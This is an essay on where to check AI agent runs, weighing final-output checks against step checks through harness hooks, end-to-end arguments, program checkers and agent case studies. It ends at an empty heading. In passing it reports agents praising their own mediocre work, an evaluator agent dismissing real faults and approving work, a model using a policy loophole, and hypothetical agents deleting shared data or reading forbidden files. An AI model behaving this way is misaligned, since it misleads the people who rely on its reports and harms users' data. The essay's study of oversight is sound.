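# The case for verifying only the final outputs of AI agent runs

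## Agent runs and the points at which they can be checked

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program, called a harness, that gives it tools to read files, run commands, query databases or operate a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which returns one answer to one question, an agent takes an instruction, acts, reads what comes back and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times, before it delivers anything. Whoever runs the agent has to find out whether its work is any good, and can check the finished result or the actions that led to it. Those who would check only the result argue that doing so is inexpensive, that agents repair many of their own mistakes, and that checking every action adds expense, delay and false alarms.

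### From instruction to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's instruction to the model. The model's response either requests a tool call, such as a command to run, or ends with a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without requesting a tool call, and control then returns to the user.

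An *agent run* is one attempt at a task by this process, from the instruction to the delivered result. A *step* is one action by the agent, such as a command or an edit, with the reasoning before it and the response it gets. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run's steps in order. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes a trajectory as τ = (s₁, …, sₙ), where each step sₜ = (θₜ, aₜ, oₜ) consists of a thought, an action and an observation, which is what the environment returned. The runs collected for the paper averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects, and 33 on a benchmark of terminal tasks. The longest run had 200 steps.

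A bug fix of about 30 steps is therefore an ordinary run. Suppose a web application lets people log in with an empty password, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses this bug in a sample task in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide to testing agents, but the steps to the fix are invented here.

| Steps | What the agent does | What comes back |
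|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Lists the project's files; reads the login code and its tests | File contents |
| 10 | Runs the existing tests | All pass, since none tries an empty password |
| 11–13 | Creates a scratch database, writes a test that sends an empty password, runs it | The test fails: the login goes through |
| 14–16 | Edits the login function | Confirmation of each edit |
| 17 | Runs all the tests | The new test passes, but two old ones now fail |
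| 18–27 | Reads the failing tests, finds that the edit locks out people who log in through another service, rewrites it | File contents, confirmations |
| 28 | Runs all the tests again | All pass |
| 29 | Deletes the scratch database | Confirmation |
| 30 | Submits the change with a closing message: the bug is fixed and all tests pass | The run ends |

### Checks during the run and after it

A *step check* is a test or judgement made by something other than the working agent while the run is still under way. A *final check* is the same kind of test or judgement, made after the agent declares the task done. In the example, a final check comes after step 30. A step check could come before or after any earlier step, and it matters which.

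A checker placed before step 29, the deletion, can inspect the command and stop it, while one placed after it can also read the response, but only once the database is gone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both positions through hooks, small checks that users attach to fixed points in a run. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the call's input and can block the call, and the agent then receives the reason so that it can try something else. Anthropic gives the example of a script that refuses any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. A hook that runs after the call also receives the tool's response, but Anthropic warns in its guide that such a hook cannot undo what the tool has done.

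*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the information available to a step check. At step t, the checker has the history hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), where q is the task and the rest is every action and observation so far. It also has one or more proposed next actions and gives each a score v(hₜ, a). The harness carries out the action with the highest score. (A step check can also be a yes or no on a single proposal.) The history hₜ contains nothing after step t. A competent checker at step 16 might well flag the agent's edit, and rightly, because the edit would have locked out some users. But the history at that point would not show that the agent would run the tests at step 17, see two failures and spend ten steps fixing the problem.

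A final check has the reverse limitation. It works on the repaired code, in which the bad edit no longer appears.

Someone could keep the trajectory and read all 30 steps once the run is over. This happens at the time of a final check, but it examines the path, so a policy of verifying only final outputs excludes it. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) divides checkers for coding agents in a similar way, into those that judge only the outcome, such as the submitted code, and those that also examine the process.

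If the final check fails, the developer can discard the work and start again, or send it back to the agent. Claude Code can run a check whenever the agent tries to stop, and if the check fails, the agent receives the reason and continues working. To prevent endless loops, Claude Code lets the agent stop after blocking it eight times in a row. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool.

### Tests the agent runs for itself

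The agent ran tests at steps 10, 13, 17 and 28. These tests produced *environment feedback*, which is the error messages, test results and other responses that the agent sees and can act on during a run. They were not step checks, because the agent ran them itself. The same test suite can provide environment feedback, a step check or a final check, depending on who runs it. When the agent runs it at step 17, the result is environment feedback. If the harness ran it automatically after every edit and halted the run on a failure, that would be a step check. If the developer's own system runs it after step 30, it is a final check.

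In its advice to users, *Give Claude a feedback loop*, Anthropic similarly distinguishes the agent's feedback loop, which runs throughout the task as often as the work requires, from the final check. A separate verifier can do the final check, starting with a fresh context so that the assumptions behind the code do not bias its verdict.

The distinction matters because the argument for checking only the result depends heavily on environment feedback. When no outsider is watching, only the two failures at step 17 steer the agent away from a bad edit. Someone who checks only final outputs should still give the agent good tests to run. Anthropic writes in its guide to best practices that when an agent has no check it can run, "looks done" is the only signal available.

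In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding models on two benchmarks and found that agents followed only 6.2–13.6% of their editing turns with a recognisable checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. This figure understates how much agents check, since an agent that edits in five turns and then tests all the edits together is counted as checking after only one of them. Even so, it suggests that agents leave much of the available feedback unused.

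An agent's own tests also tend to miss the errors that the agent overlooked. In one case described by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to write a Python program that behaved like an existing one in COBOL, an old business language. The Python program passed the agent's own tests for valid and invalid transactions. A second model, starting afresh with access to the same files, tried a sum that came out negative and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign where the COBOL record had no room for one. The agent fixed the fault, and its work passed the benchmark's grader. In a comparison run without the second model, the agent declared success, but its work failed.

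That second model performed a final check. Zhang and colleagues also tried having the harness prompt the agent to recheck its own work just before finishing. This recheck happens at the same point in the run, but it does not count as a final check here because the agent does it itself.

### What a final check can examine

A finished run leaves behind at least three things that a checker might look at, and they can disagree.

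A run leaves a closing message, a delivered artifact and an *end state*. In the example, the agent reports in its closing message that the bug is fixed and the tests pass, and the artifact is the changed code. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, although every run also ends with a message. The end state is the condition of the files, databases and outside systems when the run stops, regardless of what the agent said it did.

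Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the gap between what an agent reports and what it has done. The agent's last message may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but it is booked only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Reading the message alone can't settle this, because a wrong report can be as fluent as a right one. For the same reason, WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, checks for the order in the underlying system rather than relying on a confirmation page.

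With code, the artifact and the end state are easier to confuse, because the artifact is part of the end state. But the end state also includes things outside the code, such as databases. Suppose other developers were using the database that the agent deleted at step 29. The agent would not mention the deletion in its closing message, the changed code would be correct, and every test of the login function would pass. A final check would catch the damage only if somebody had thought to include the database in it.

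Something similar happened in a run that Zhang and colleagues report. An agent had to set up a system that publishes different branches of a code repository as web pages. When prompted to recheck its work before finishing, it sensibly tested the system by publishing trial content, but it left that content in place and the run failed. In a run without the prompt, the agent restored the required content and passed.

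"Checking the final output" covers policies of very different strength. The weakest is reading the agent's closing message, and most of the case for final-only checking would fail if it meant only that. The serious version is to test the artifact and, where the agent can change anything else, to inspect the end state too.

### Who checks, and how checks go wrong

The checker can be a program, a model or a person. A program might run a test suite, compare an answer with the expected one or query a database. Programs are fast, cheap and consistent, but they can fail when correct work takes a form that their writers did not foresee. A *model judge* is a language model used as a checker. It can assess open-ended work such as a written report, but its verdicts vary between attempts, and somebody has to compare them with human verdicts before relying on them. People set the standard for the other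 two, but they are slow and expensive.

All three can work during a run or after it. In Claude Code, a hook may be a script, a single yes-or-no question to a model, or a second agent that opens files and runs commands before it answers. A hook can also send a proposed command to the user for approval. For the login bug, a developer might have a program run the tests, ask a model judge whether the code is readable, and glance over the change before merging it.

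Any checker can err in two ways, by rejecting correct work (a *false alarm*) or by passing faulty work (a *missed error*).

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% when Anthropic tested it on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Some of the failures were false alarms. A researcher found that the grader was marking down "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance and nobody could reproduce them exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The change of harness accounts for an unknown part of that 53-point rise, so false alarms don't explain all of it.

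Missed errors are harder to notice than false alarms because nobody rechecks work that has passed. A checker that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, so a single accuracy figure can make a useless checker look good. The untrained model judge in Hu and Chong's experiment was right 57% of the time while passing nearly every failed run. Judging a checker therefore requires both its false-alarm rate and its missed-error rate, whether it checks steps or final outputs. A step check raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless command and misses an error when it lets a destructive one through.

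### Accepting work, measuring agents and training them

People check agent runs for different purposes, and the same test can serve all of them.

The developer with the login bug wants to decide whether to accept this piece of work. The developer has one run to judge and usually no reference answer to compare it with, and a wrong decision would have bad consequences. The question is where to put the checks to help the developer make that decision.

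A company comparing two agents runs each on many tasks prepared in advance, often with known solutions, and cares about the overall success rate. Occasional wrong verdicts matter less, provided they do not favour one agent. The rate is also of little use for judging any single run. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will get three out of three right only about 42% of the time, and nobody can tell from the percentage which attempt went wrong.

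A laboratory that trains a model uses checks as a source of reward, so training makes whatever passes more likely in future. Hu and Chong trained their model judge this way, with a reward of +1 when its verdict on a run agreed with the software's test results and −1 when it did not. A missed error does more damage in training than in measurement, because training reinforces the fault over thousands of runs.

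Most of the published evidence on checking comes from measurement and training, where researchers can grade thousands of runs against known answers. This evidence applies to acceptance, but imperfectly. Benchmarks come with a grader, but a developer with a new bug often has none, so any comparison between checking the result and checking the steps should include the effort of writing one. Benchmark runs also usually take place in sealed environments that the researchers discard afterwards, so deleting a database there has no consequences unless the grader checks for it.

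## The argument for checking only the finished result

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A check on the finished result is cheap, and its verdict is reliable.
2. Agents usually repair their own mistakes before they finish.
3. Step checks cost money and time, and they reject some good work.
4. Many routes lead to a good result, so rules about the route punish valid ones.

Conclusion: whoever runs an agent should check the finished result and leave the steps unchecked.

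### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument fails without premise 1. If the final check often passes faulty work, the person running the agent has no other safeguard, because nobody else has looked at the run. The check also saves no effort if it takes as much work as redoing the task.

Premise 3 is meant to justify the word "only". If step checks required no resources and were never wrong, adding them to the final check would have no downside.

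Premise 2 affects cost more than correctness. An agent that never repairs a mistake still can't get bad work past a reliable final check. Its runs just fail more often, and somebody pays for the repeats. Suppose a run costs c, the final check costs f, and each of n step checks costs s. Let p be the chance that a run succeeds without step checks, and q the chance that it succeeds with them. If the final check is always right and every failed run starts again from the beginning, one good result costs on average (c + f)/p without step checks and (c + f + ns)/q with them. Step checks then pay for themselves only when

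q/p > 1 + ns/(c + f).

Suppose a run costs $5, the final check costs 50 cents, and each of 30 step checks costs 5 cents. Without step checks, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs an average of $6.88 per good result. Adding the step checks would raise that to at least $7.00, even if they made every run succeed. But if the agent succeeds only half the time, a good result costs $11.00, and step checks that raise the success rate to 70% bring the cost down to $10.00. So the better agents are at recovering from errors, the harder it is for step checks to save more than they cost. A fuller calculation would also include the money saved when a step check stops a failing run early, and the time lost while runs wait for step checks to finish.

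Premise 4 strengthens the case but isn't essential to it. It explains one way step checks come to reject good work. It counts against a rule that prescribes a sequence of steps, but much less against a rule that forbids a single destructive command, because few valid routes need that command.

The formula also relies on an unstated premise, that discarding a failed run loses nothing except the money spent on it. If the agent fixing the login bug deletes a database that other developers are using, a second attempt won't bring it back. The conclusion therefore needs a fifth premise, that mistakes along the way do no lasting harm and that everything that matters shows up in what the final check examines.

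### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar choice forty years ago. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which part of a computer system should guarantee that data arrive intact. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk, the network splits it into packets and carries them to B, and another part of the program writes the file to B's disk.

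Things can go wrong at every stage. A disk may return bad data, the software may copy it incorrectly, and a processor or memory chip may have a temporary fault. The network may lose, alter or duplicate a packet, and either computer may crash partway through.

One remedy is to give each stage its own duplicate copies, error detection and retries. Saltzer and colleagues object that guarding against software mistakes this way would require writing correct programs, which is hard, and that the person who wrote the file-transfer program did not write all the software involved. They also consider it wasteful to do everything three times if failures are rare.

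They call the alternative "end-to-end check and retry". A stores the file with a checksum, a number computed from the contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. After the transfer, B reads its new copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer counts as done; otherwise, the program can start again from the beginning.

Suppose the network guaranteed perfect delivery of every packet. Packets would no longer be lost or altered, but the transfer could still fail because of disk errors, bugs in the copying software or crashes. The program would still have to compare checksums at the end, and with that check in place, the guarantee would affect only how often the program has to retry, not whether the file finally arrives intact.

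Relying on intermediate checks can let errors through, as happened on a network at M.I.T. The network verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway to the next, so application programmers assumed that transmission was reliable and nobody thought to check the files on arrival. The checks worked as designed, but nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

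Saltzer and colleagues also see value in checks along the way. They consider a network that drops one message in a hundred. The chance that a whole file arrives correctly shrinks exponentially with its length, so the expected time to transmit it grows exponentially. At that loss rate, a file of 100 messages needs about 2.7 attempts on average, and one of 1,000 messages needs about 23,000. Early checks save time here. For example, B can periodically send back a checksum of what it has received so far, so that A resends only the damaged portion. Saltzer and colleagues treat the amount of early checking as a performance trade-off, and the final check as a requirement for correctness.

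The same arithmetic would apply to an agent that never recovered from a mistake. If each step went right with probability 0.99, a 30-step run would succeed 74% of the time and a 200-step run 13% of the time. But an agent may notice its own bad edit and rewrite it, which corrects errors in a run much as resending lost packets does in a network. Premise 2 therefore matters more as runs get longer.

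The paper also calls the argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and notes that it depends on identifying the ends correctly. In a telephone call, the ends are the two people talking. If a word drops out, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it, and pausing to recover every damaged packet would make the conversation worse. If the same speech is a recorded message, the listener can't ask, so the network's accuracy becomes valuable. An agent run resembles the telephone call when someone can send faulty work back, and the recorded message when the result goes straight into use.

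Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, adds that even the final check can miss errors, because a file can change in a way that happens to leave its checksum the same. Moors also notes that most programs do not follow the advice to check the final result. They rely on TCP, the internet's standard protocol for dependable delivery, which does not detect errors that arise when the receiving computer writes to its disk. Programmers want to avoid writing their own checks, and errors inside a single computer are rare enough to ignore. In Moors's view, where to check depends on which parts of the system one trusts.

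Some network bridges, devices that join two networks, forward packets immediately while few contain errors, and automatically switch to holding and checking each packet when the error rate rises. This avoids the delay of checking every packet at every bridge when errors are rare. An operator of agents could similarly add checks on intermediate steps only for the kinds of task that keep failing final checks.

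File transfer has a large advantage over agent work because the original file remains on A's disk. A failed transfer destroys nothing, and the final check can compare the new copy with the original. Somebody who asks an agent to write a program usually has no correct program to compare the result with.

### Checking an output instead of the program

Theoretical computer scientists have studied how to check an answer that nobody knows in advance. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) developed a theory of checking a program's output on a particular input instead of proving the program correct on every input. According to a summary of a research grant for this work, listed on Grantome, the motive was that people often run a general program on only one or a few inputs and need those few answers to be right.

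Its example is deciding whether two graphs, meaning networks of points joined by lines, are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers yes and supplies the matching of points, anyone can verify the matching line by line. If it answers no, there is nothing to inspect, but a checker can test the answer by questioning the program. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph matches the first one. If the graphs really are different, a correct program will say yes when the checker picked the first graph and no when it picked the second. If they are the same, the program can't tell which one was shuffled, so its answer will disagree with the checker's choice half the time. After 20 rounds, a wrong "no" has about a one in a million chance of going undetected.

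Agents' answers also vary in how easy they are to check. If an agent reports a security hole and supplies the input that triggers it, a checker can easily verify the claim. Checking a report that the agent found no security holes takes far more work.

Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's formal definition. A checker for a problem receives a program P, an input I and a confidence level k, and may run P as often as it likes. It must satisfy two conditions:

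- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker outputs "CORRECT" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P's answer on I is wrong, the checker outputs "BUGGY" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

A trivial checker would solve the problem again with a program known to be right. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem. Their checker for modular exponentiation, a central calculation in RSA encryption, meets that standard. For an exponent b, the fastest known method needs a number of multiplications proportional to log b. The number the checker needs grows only with log log b, apart from a similar small term for the modulus. If b is 1,000 binary digits long, log b is about 1,000 and log log b is about 10.

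They list advantages that carry over well to agents. A checker tests the entire computation, including the hardware and the operating system, and works for any other program that solves the same problem. Likewise, a company can keep a good final check when it replaces the model or the harness, but it may have to change its checks on particular steps.

The definition, however, guarantees acceptance only when P is correct on all inputs. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) notes that the checker may accept or reject if P is right on this input but wrong on another. No agent is right on every task, so for agents the theory limits missed errors but not false alarms. The time limit also excludes the runs of P that the checker requests. This matters little when P is a fast calculation, but repeating a four-hour agent run ten times takes 40 hours of running time.

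McConnell and colleagues avoid both difficulties by using *certifying algorithms*, which return each answer with a witness, evidence that a simple checker can use to confirm that particular answer. For example, a program might decide whether the points of a graph can be split into two groups so that every line runs between the groups. The witness for a yes is the split itself, and the witness for a no is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which makes any such split impossible. The user can check either witness without trusting the program or knowing how it found the witness.

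A developer can also ask an agent for a witness. In the login example, the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new, which is direct evidence that the agent fixed the bug. To check that the agent broke nothing else, the developer needs the rest of the test suite. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody had found a suitable witness, and they call finding one an art form that is still developing. Premise 1 therefore holds for only some tasks.

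### Wei's asymmetry of verification

In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by how much easier they are to verify than to solve. Solving a sudoku takes many trials, while checking a completed one is trivial. BrowseComp is a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Finding an answer to one of its questions may require reading hundreds of pages, while confirming it may require far fewer.

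For other tasks, checking the result is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Sometimes checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Research reports written by agents are also hard to check, and a final check can easily take more work than writing the report did.

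According to Wei, people can shift this balance by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, checking a competition maths problem takes a moment. With a broad set of test cases, a programming site can check any submission without anybody reading the code. Whether this preparation reduces the total work depends on how often it is reused. A test suite used on a thousand runs adds very little work per run, but writing one for a single unusual bug may take longer than reading the fix carefully.

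Wei's essay is mainly about training. Wei uses the term "verifier's law" for the idea that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is verifiable if it has an objective truth that everyone accepts, checks are quick and many can run at once, the verdicts have little noise, and a score ranks solutions by quality. A developer deciding whether to accept a single piece of work doesn't need the ranking or the ability to run many checks at once, but does need a verdict with little noise.

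The law still bears indirectly on where to check. If it is right, agents will improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to verify, so premises 1 and 2 will tend to hold for the same tasks. They will also tend to fail together, because agents will have had less useful training on tasks with unreliable final checks and will make more mistakes for those checks to miss.

### Anthropic's advice on grading outcomes

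Anthropic states premise 4 most plainly in its January 2026 guide to testing agents. It observes that test writers tend to require particular tool calls in a particular order, and that such tests break easily because agents regularly find valid approaches the writers did not foresee. It advises that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

This advice is about measuring agents, not deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work. A test that fails an agent for taking a valid but unexpected route makes the agent look worse than it is. That does not show that a company should let an agent work unobserved on a customer's account.

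In the same guide, Anthropic also recommends studying the transcripts of many runs, because only a transcript shows whether a failed run contained a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. In some cases it suggests grading the transcripts too, to assess how an agent uses its tools or treats a user. In one sample test, a customer-service agent processing a refund must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100. An agent that skipped the identity check could leave the same refund in the database. Anthropic also warns that an agent's mistakes can spread and compound over many turns, which is the usual reason for wanting to catch them early.

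A check on the final result can still fail good work if it defines success too narrowly. The guide mentions a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written. Checking only results avoids failing a run for taking an unexpected route, but whoever writes the check still has to anticipate what good results look like.

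### From grading every sprint to one pass at the end

In March 2026, Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a harness that builds complete web applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner agent expands the request into a specification, a generator agent writes the code, and an evaluator agent operates the running application through a browser as a user would. Rajasekaran used a separate agent for evaluation because agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. He told the planner to leave out technical detail because one wrong detail would carry over into everything built on it. This applies premise 4 to planning, since Rajasekaran preferred to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how.

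The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and divided the work into sprints of one feature each. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. Afterwards, the evaluator tested the interface, server and database, and graded the work for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults. These grades were coarse step checks, because each check covered a whole sprint of commands and edits.

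Rajasekaran tried this version on a request for a program to make retro video games. The planner produced a specification of 16 features over ten sprints, and the sprint for the level editor alone had 27 criteria. The run took about six hours and cost about $200, according to Prabaker and Wilson (2026) in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues. That was more than 20 times the cost of a single agent working alone on the same request. The lone agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced playable games, with some rough physics and a wall too high to jump. The comparison is evidence for having a planner and an evaluator, but it does not show when the evaluator should do its work.

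Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt cut drastically and performed worse than the original, and it didn't show which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one component at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could keep a long build coherent by itself. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only once, at the end.

To test the new version, Rajasekaran asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. The generator built for more than two of those hours without a break for grading and tested its own work before handing it over, but the evaluator still found that core features required by the specification were missing. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the program had no instrument panels or visual editors for sound effects. After the generator did more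 work, the evaluator found in a second round that the record button lit up without recording anything, that users could not split clips or resize them by dragging, and that the effects still had number sliders instead of graphs. The finished program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls, and Rajasekaran used it to make a short piece of music.

The case supports checking at the end in that the evaluator found serious faults late and the generator could still fix them. It gives weaker support to premise 2, since the generator left those faults in place until the evaluator pointed them out. Anyone who had relied on the generator's own tests would have accepted a program that could not record.

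The evaluator also took effort to build. In early trials it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement differed from a human's, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. It also could not hear, and Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened to the program's music found it poor. Wei's essay gives a website as an example of something that any layperson can verify quickly. A layperson can quickly tell that a game's controls do nothing, but finding every fault in a large application takes much more work.

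None of this shows that grading at the end is better than grading every sprint. The $124 run had a newer model, a different task and a simpler structure than the $200 run, and according to the published account of Prabaker and Wilson's talk, the two are not a matched cost comparison. Separating the causes would require building the music program with Opus 4.6 several times under each grading schedule, and Anthropic has published no such experiment. Rajasekaran concludes only that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task exceeds what the model does reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead on easier tasks. This applies to a final evaluator as much as to one that grades every sprint, and which tasks need an evaluator changes with each new model.

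### Cursor's browser project

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, took the same approach further and on a larger scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, from early 2026, describes how hundreds of agents working at once wrote a web browser from scratch, producing more than a million lines of code in close to a week. Planner agents divided the project into tasks. Each worker agent completed a task on its own copy of the code, then added the change to the shared version, a step called a commit.

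At first Cursor had an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts before changes were merged. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and Cursor removed it after finding that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also dropped a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue.

The team also stopped requiring fully correct code before every commit. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that under this rule a single typo could halt the whole system, because many workers would abandon their own tasks to fix it at once and get in each other's way. Without the rule, errors got into the code, but other agents soon fixed them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant, and that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and made 10 million tool calls over a week.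 In a later run, the agents restructured the entire project and left it badly broken for a time, but got it working again within a few days.

Cursor's old rule of checking each commit was either a final check or a step check, depending on what counts as the run, because a commit ends a worker's task but is also one small step in building a browser. Cursor stopped checking at the end of each short run and relied on the larger system to recover. Rajasekaran's sprints could likewise be described as ten short runs that each ended in a final check. Advice to check only at the end therefore means little until someone has decided how much work a run includes. Saltzer and colleagues gave a similar warning about identifying the ends of a network.

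Cursor's figures do not isolate the effect of dropping the checks. During the project, the team switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models and repeatedly rewrote the agents' instructions. It also split the code into separate packages, which cut compile time enough to make a later run several times faster than earlier ones. Lin gives no commit rate under the old rule and no figure for the error rate, and Cursor published no controlled comparison. Commits are also a doubtful measure of progress, since a commit that introduces an error and another that repairs it both add to the count. Cursor could also tolerate some errors because it never meant the browser for outside use.

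Lin suggests that when such a system builds software for people to use, it needs a final "green" branch, a version of the code in which everything works. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the shared code and quickly fix what is broken before release. Lin does not report how long these fixes took for the browser or how many errors remained, so the drawbacks of postponing the checks are unknown.

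## The argument for checking along the way

Cursor could leave errors in its browser for days because nobody depended on the browser. Supporters of step checks are thinking of runs that people rely on, and they give four reasons for checking the work before the agent finishes.

An early mistake can spoil the work that follows. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for agents with checks at several levels, addresses long tasks in which "one unchecked intermediate result contaminates everything downstream". If the agent fixing the login bug picked the wrong function at step 5, it might write a test for that function, edit the function and report success, and the test, edit and report would all agree with each other.

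A failure found only at the end wastes the whole run, and the failed test may not show where the trouble began. If a $5 run of 30 steps goes wrong at step 3, stopping it there costs about 50 cents. Afoud and Wu propose separate checkers for the request, the plan and each step, so that a rejection shows which level to redo. They tried part of this design with a small model on questions that each require four linked lookups. Two versions of the agent without checks answered none of the questions in ten attempts and kept going until they hit a limit. A version with checks answered eight times and declined twice. The ten attempts covered only five different questions. The version with checks also checked the final answer, so the pilot can't show how much the step checks contributed.

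Some actions, such as deleting a shared database, can't be undone.

Finally, an agent can reach a correct result by unacceptable means. It might answer a question about salaries correctly after opening a file it had no permission to read. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for grading agents that work with stored records, is based on the principle that "the evidence path is part of the answer", so it treats a true answer as invalid if the agent could not have reached it within the task's rules.

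Lost data and broken rules are stronger objections to final-only checking than spoiled work and wasted runs, because even a perfect check of the final output would not prevent the loss or the violation.

### How errors compound

Supporters often use arithmetic to show the danger of early mistakes, much as Saltzer and colleagues did for lost messages. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), "even a small per-step error rate compounds across dependent steps". If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N steps are right is pᴺ. For steps that are 99% reliable, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates this chance as 90.4% over 10 steps, 36.6% over 100 and 0.004% over 1,000.

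This is the chance that the agent makes no mistakes. It equals the chance of success only if no error is ever repaired, and the agent in the login example did repair its bad edit. Suppose that an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any damage. Its chance of success then becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ᴺ.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step of a 100-step run succeeds 61% of the time if it repairs half its errors and 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. The figures are the same if an outside checker catches those errors instead. The arithmetic therefore supports step checks only to the extent that agents miss their own mistakes.

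The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between errors can make the true success rate much higher or lower than pᴺ. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the formula predicted a 33% success rate on long tasks for one model, whose actual rate was 22%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent runs, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

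As models improve, small gains in reliability per step also compound into much longer runs without errors, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) observes. At 99% reliability per step, an agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A company that sets up step checks for today's model may need far fewer of them for the next one.

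### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

The preference for checking steps comes partly from research on training language models to solve maths problems. Researchers disagreed about whether to reward a model for each correct reasoning step (process supervision) or only for a correct final answer (outcome supervision).

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. The researchers trained one model to imitate worked solutions written by people and another only on whether its final answers were right. Each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers took each model's most common answer. The error rates were close, at 22.3% for the first model and 23.5% for the second.

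The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of those from the model trained on worked solutions and 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers. The annotators often disagreed, so both figures are rough. In one case, the model trained on answers correctly calculated that somebody used 12 face masks in two days, but one of its steps said "there are 2 days in a day".

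Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback tends to suit tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits the rest. A measure can be reliable but incomplete. Checking for the answer of 12 face masks is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't cover the explanation, which a pupil would need.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder competition problems and collected far more human feedback. People labelled individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, providing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores solutions, and trained another on final answers alone. Each reward model then chose one of 1,860 finished solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared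 with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed. Labelling the steps again gave better results. They attribute this to step labels showing where a mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

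OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also argued that rewarding steps has a safety benefit because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment did not test this claim, because the researchers never used the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### DeepSeek's return to outcomes

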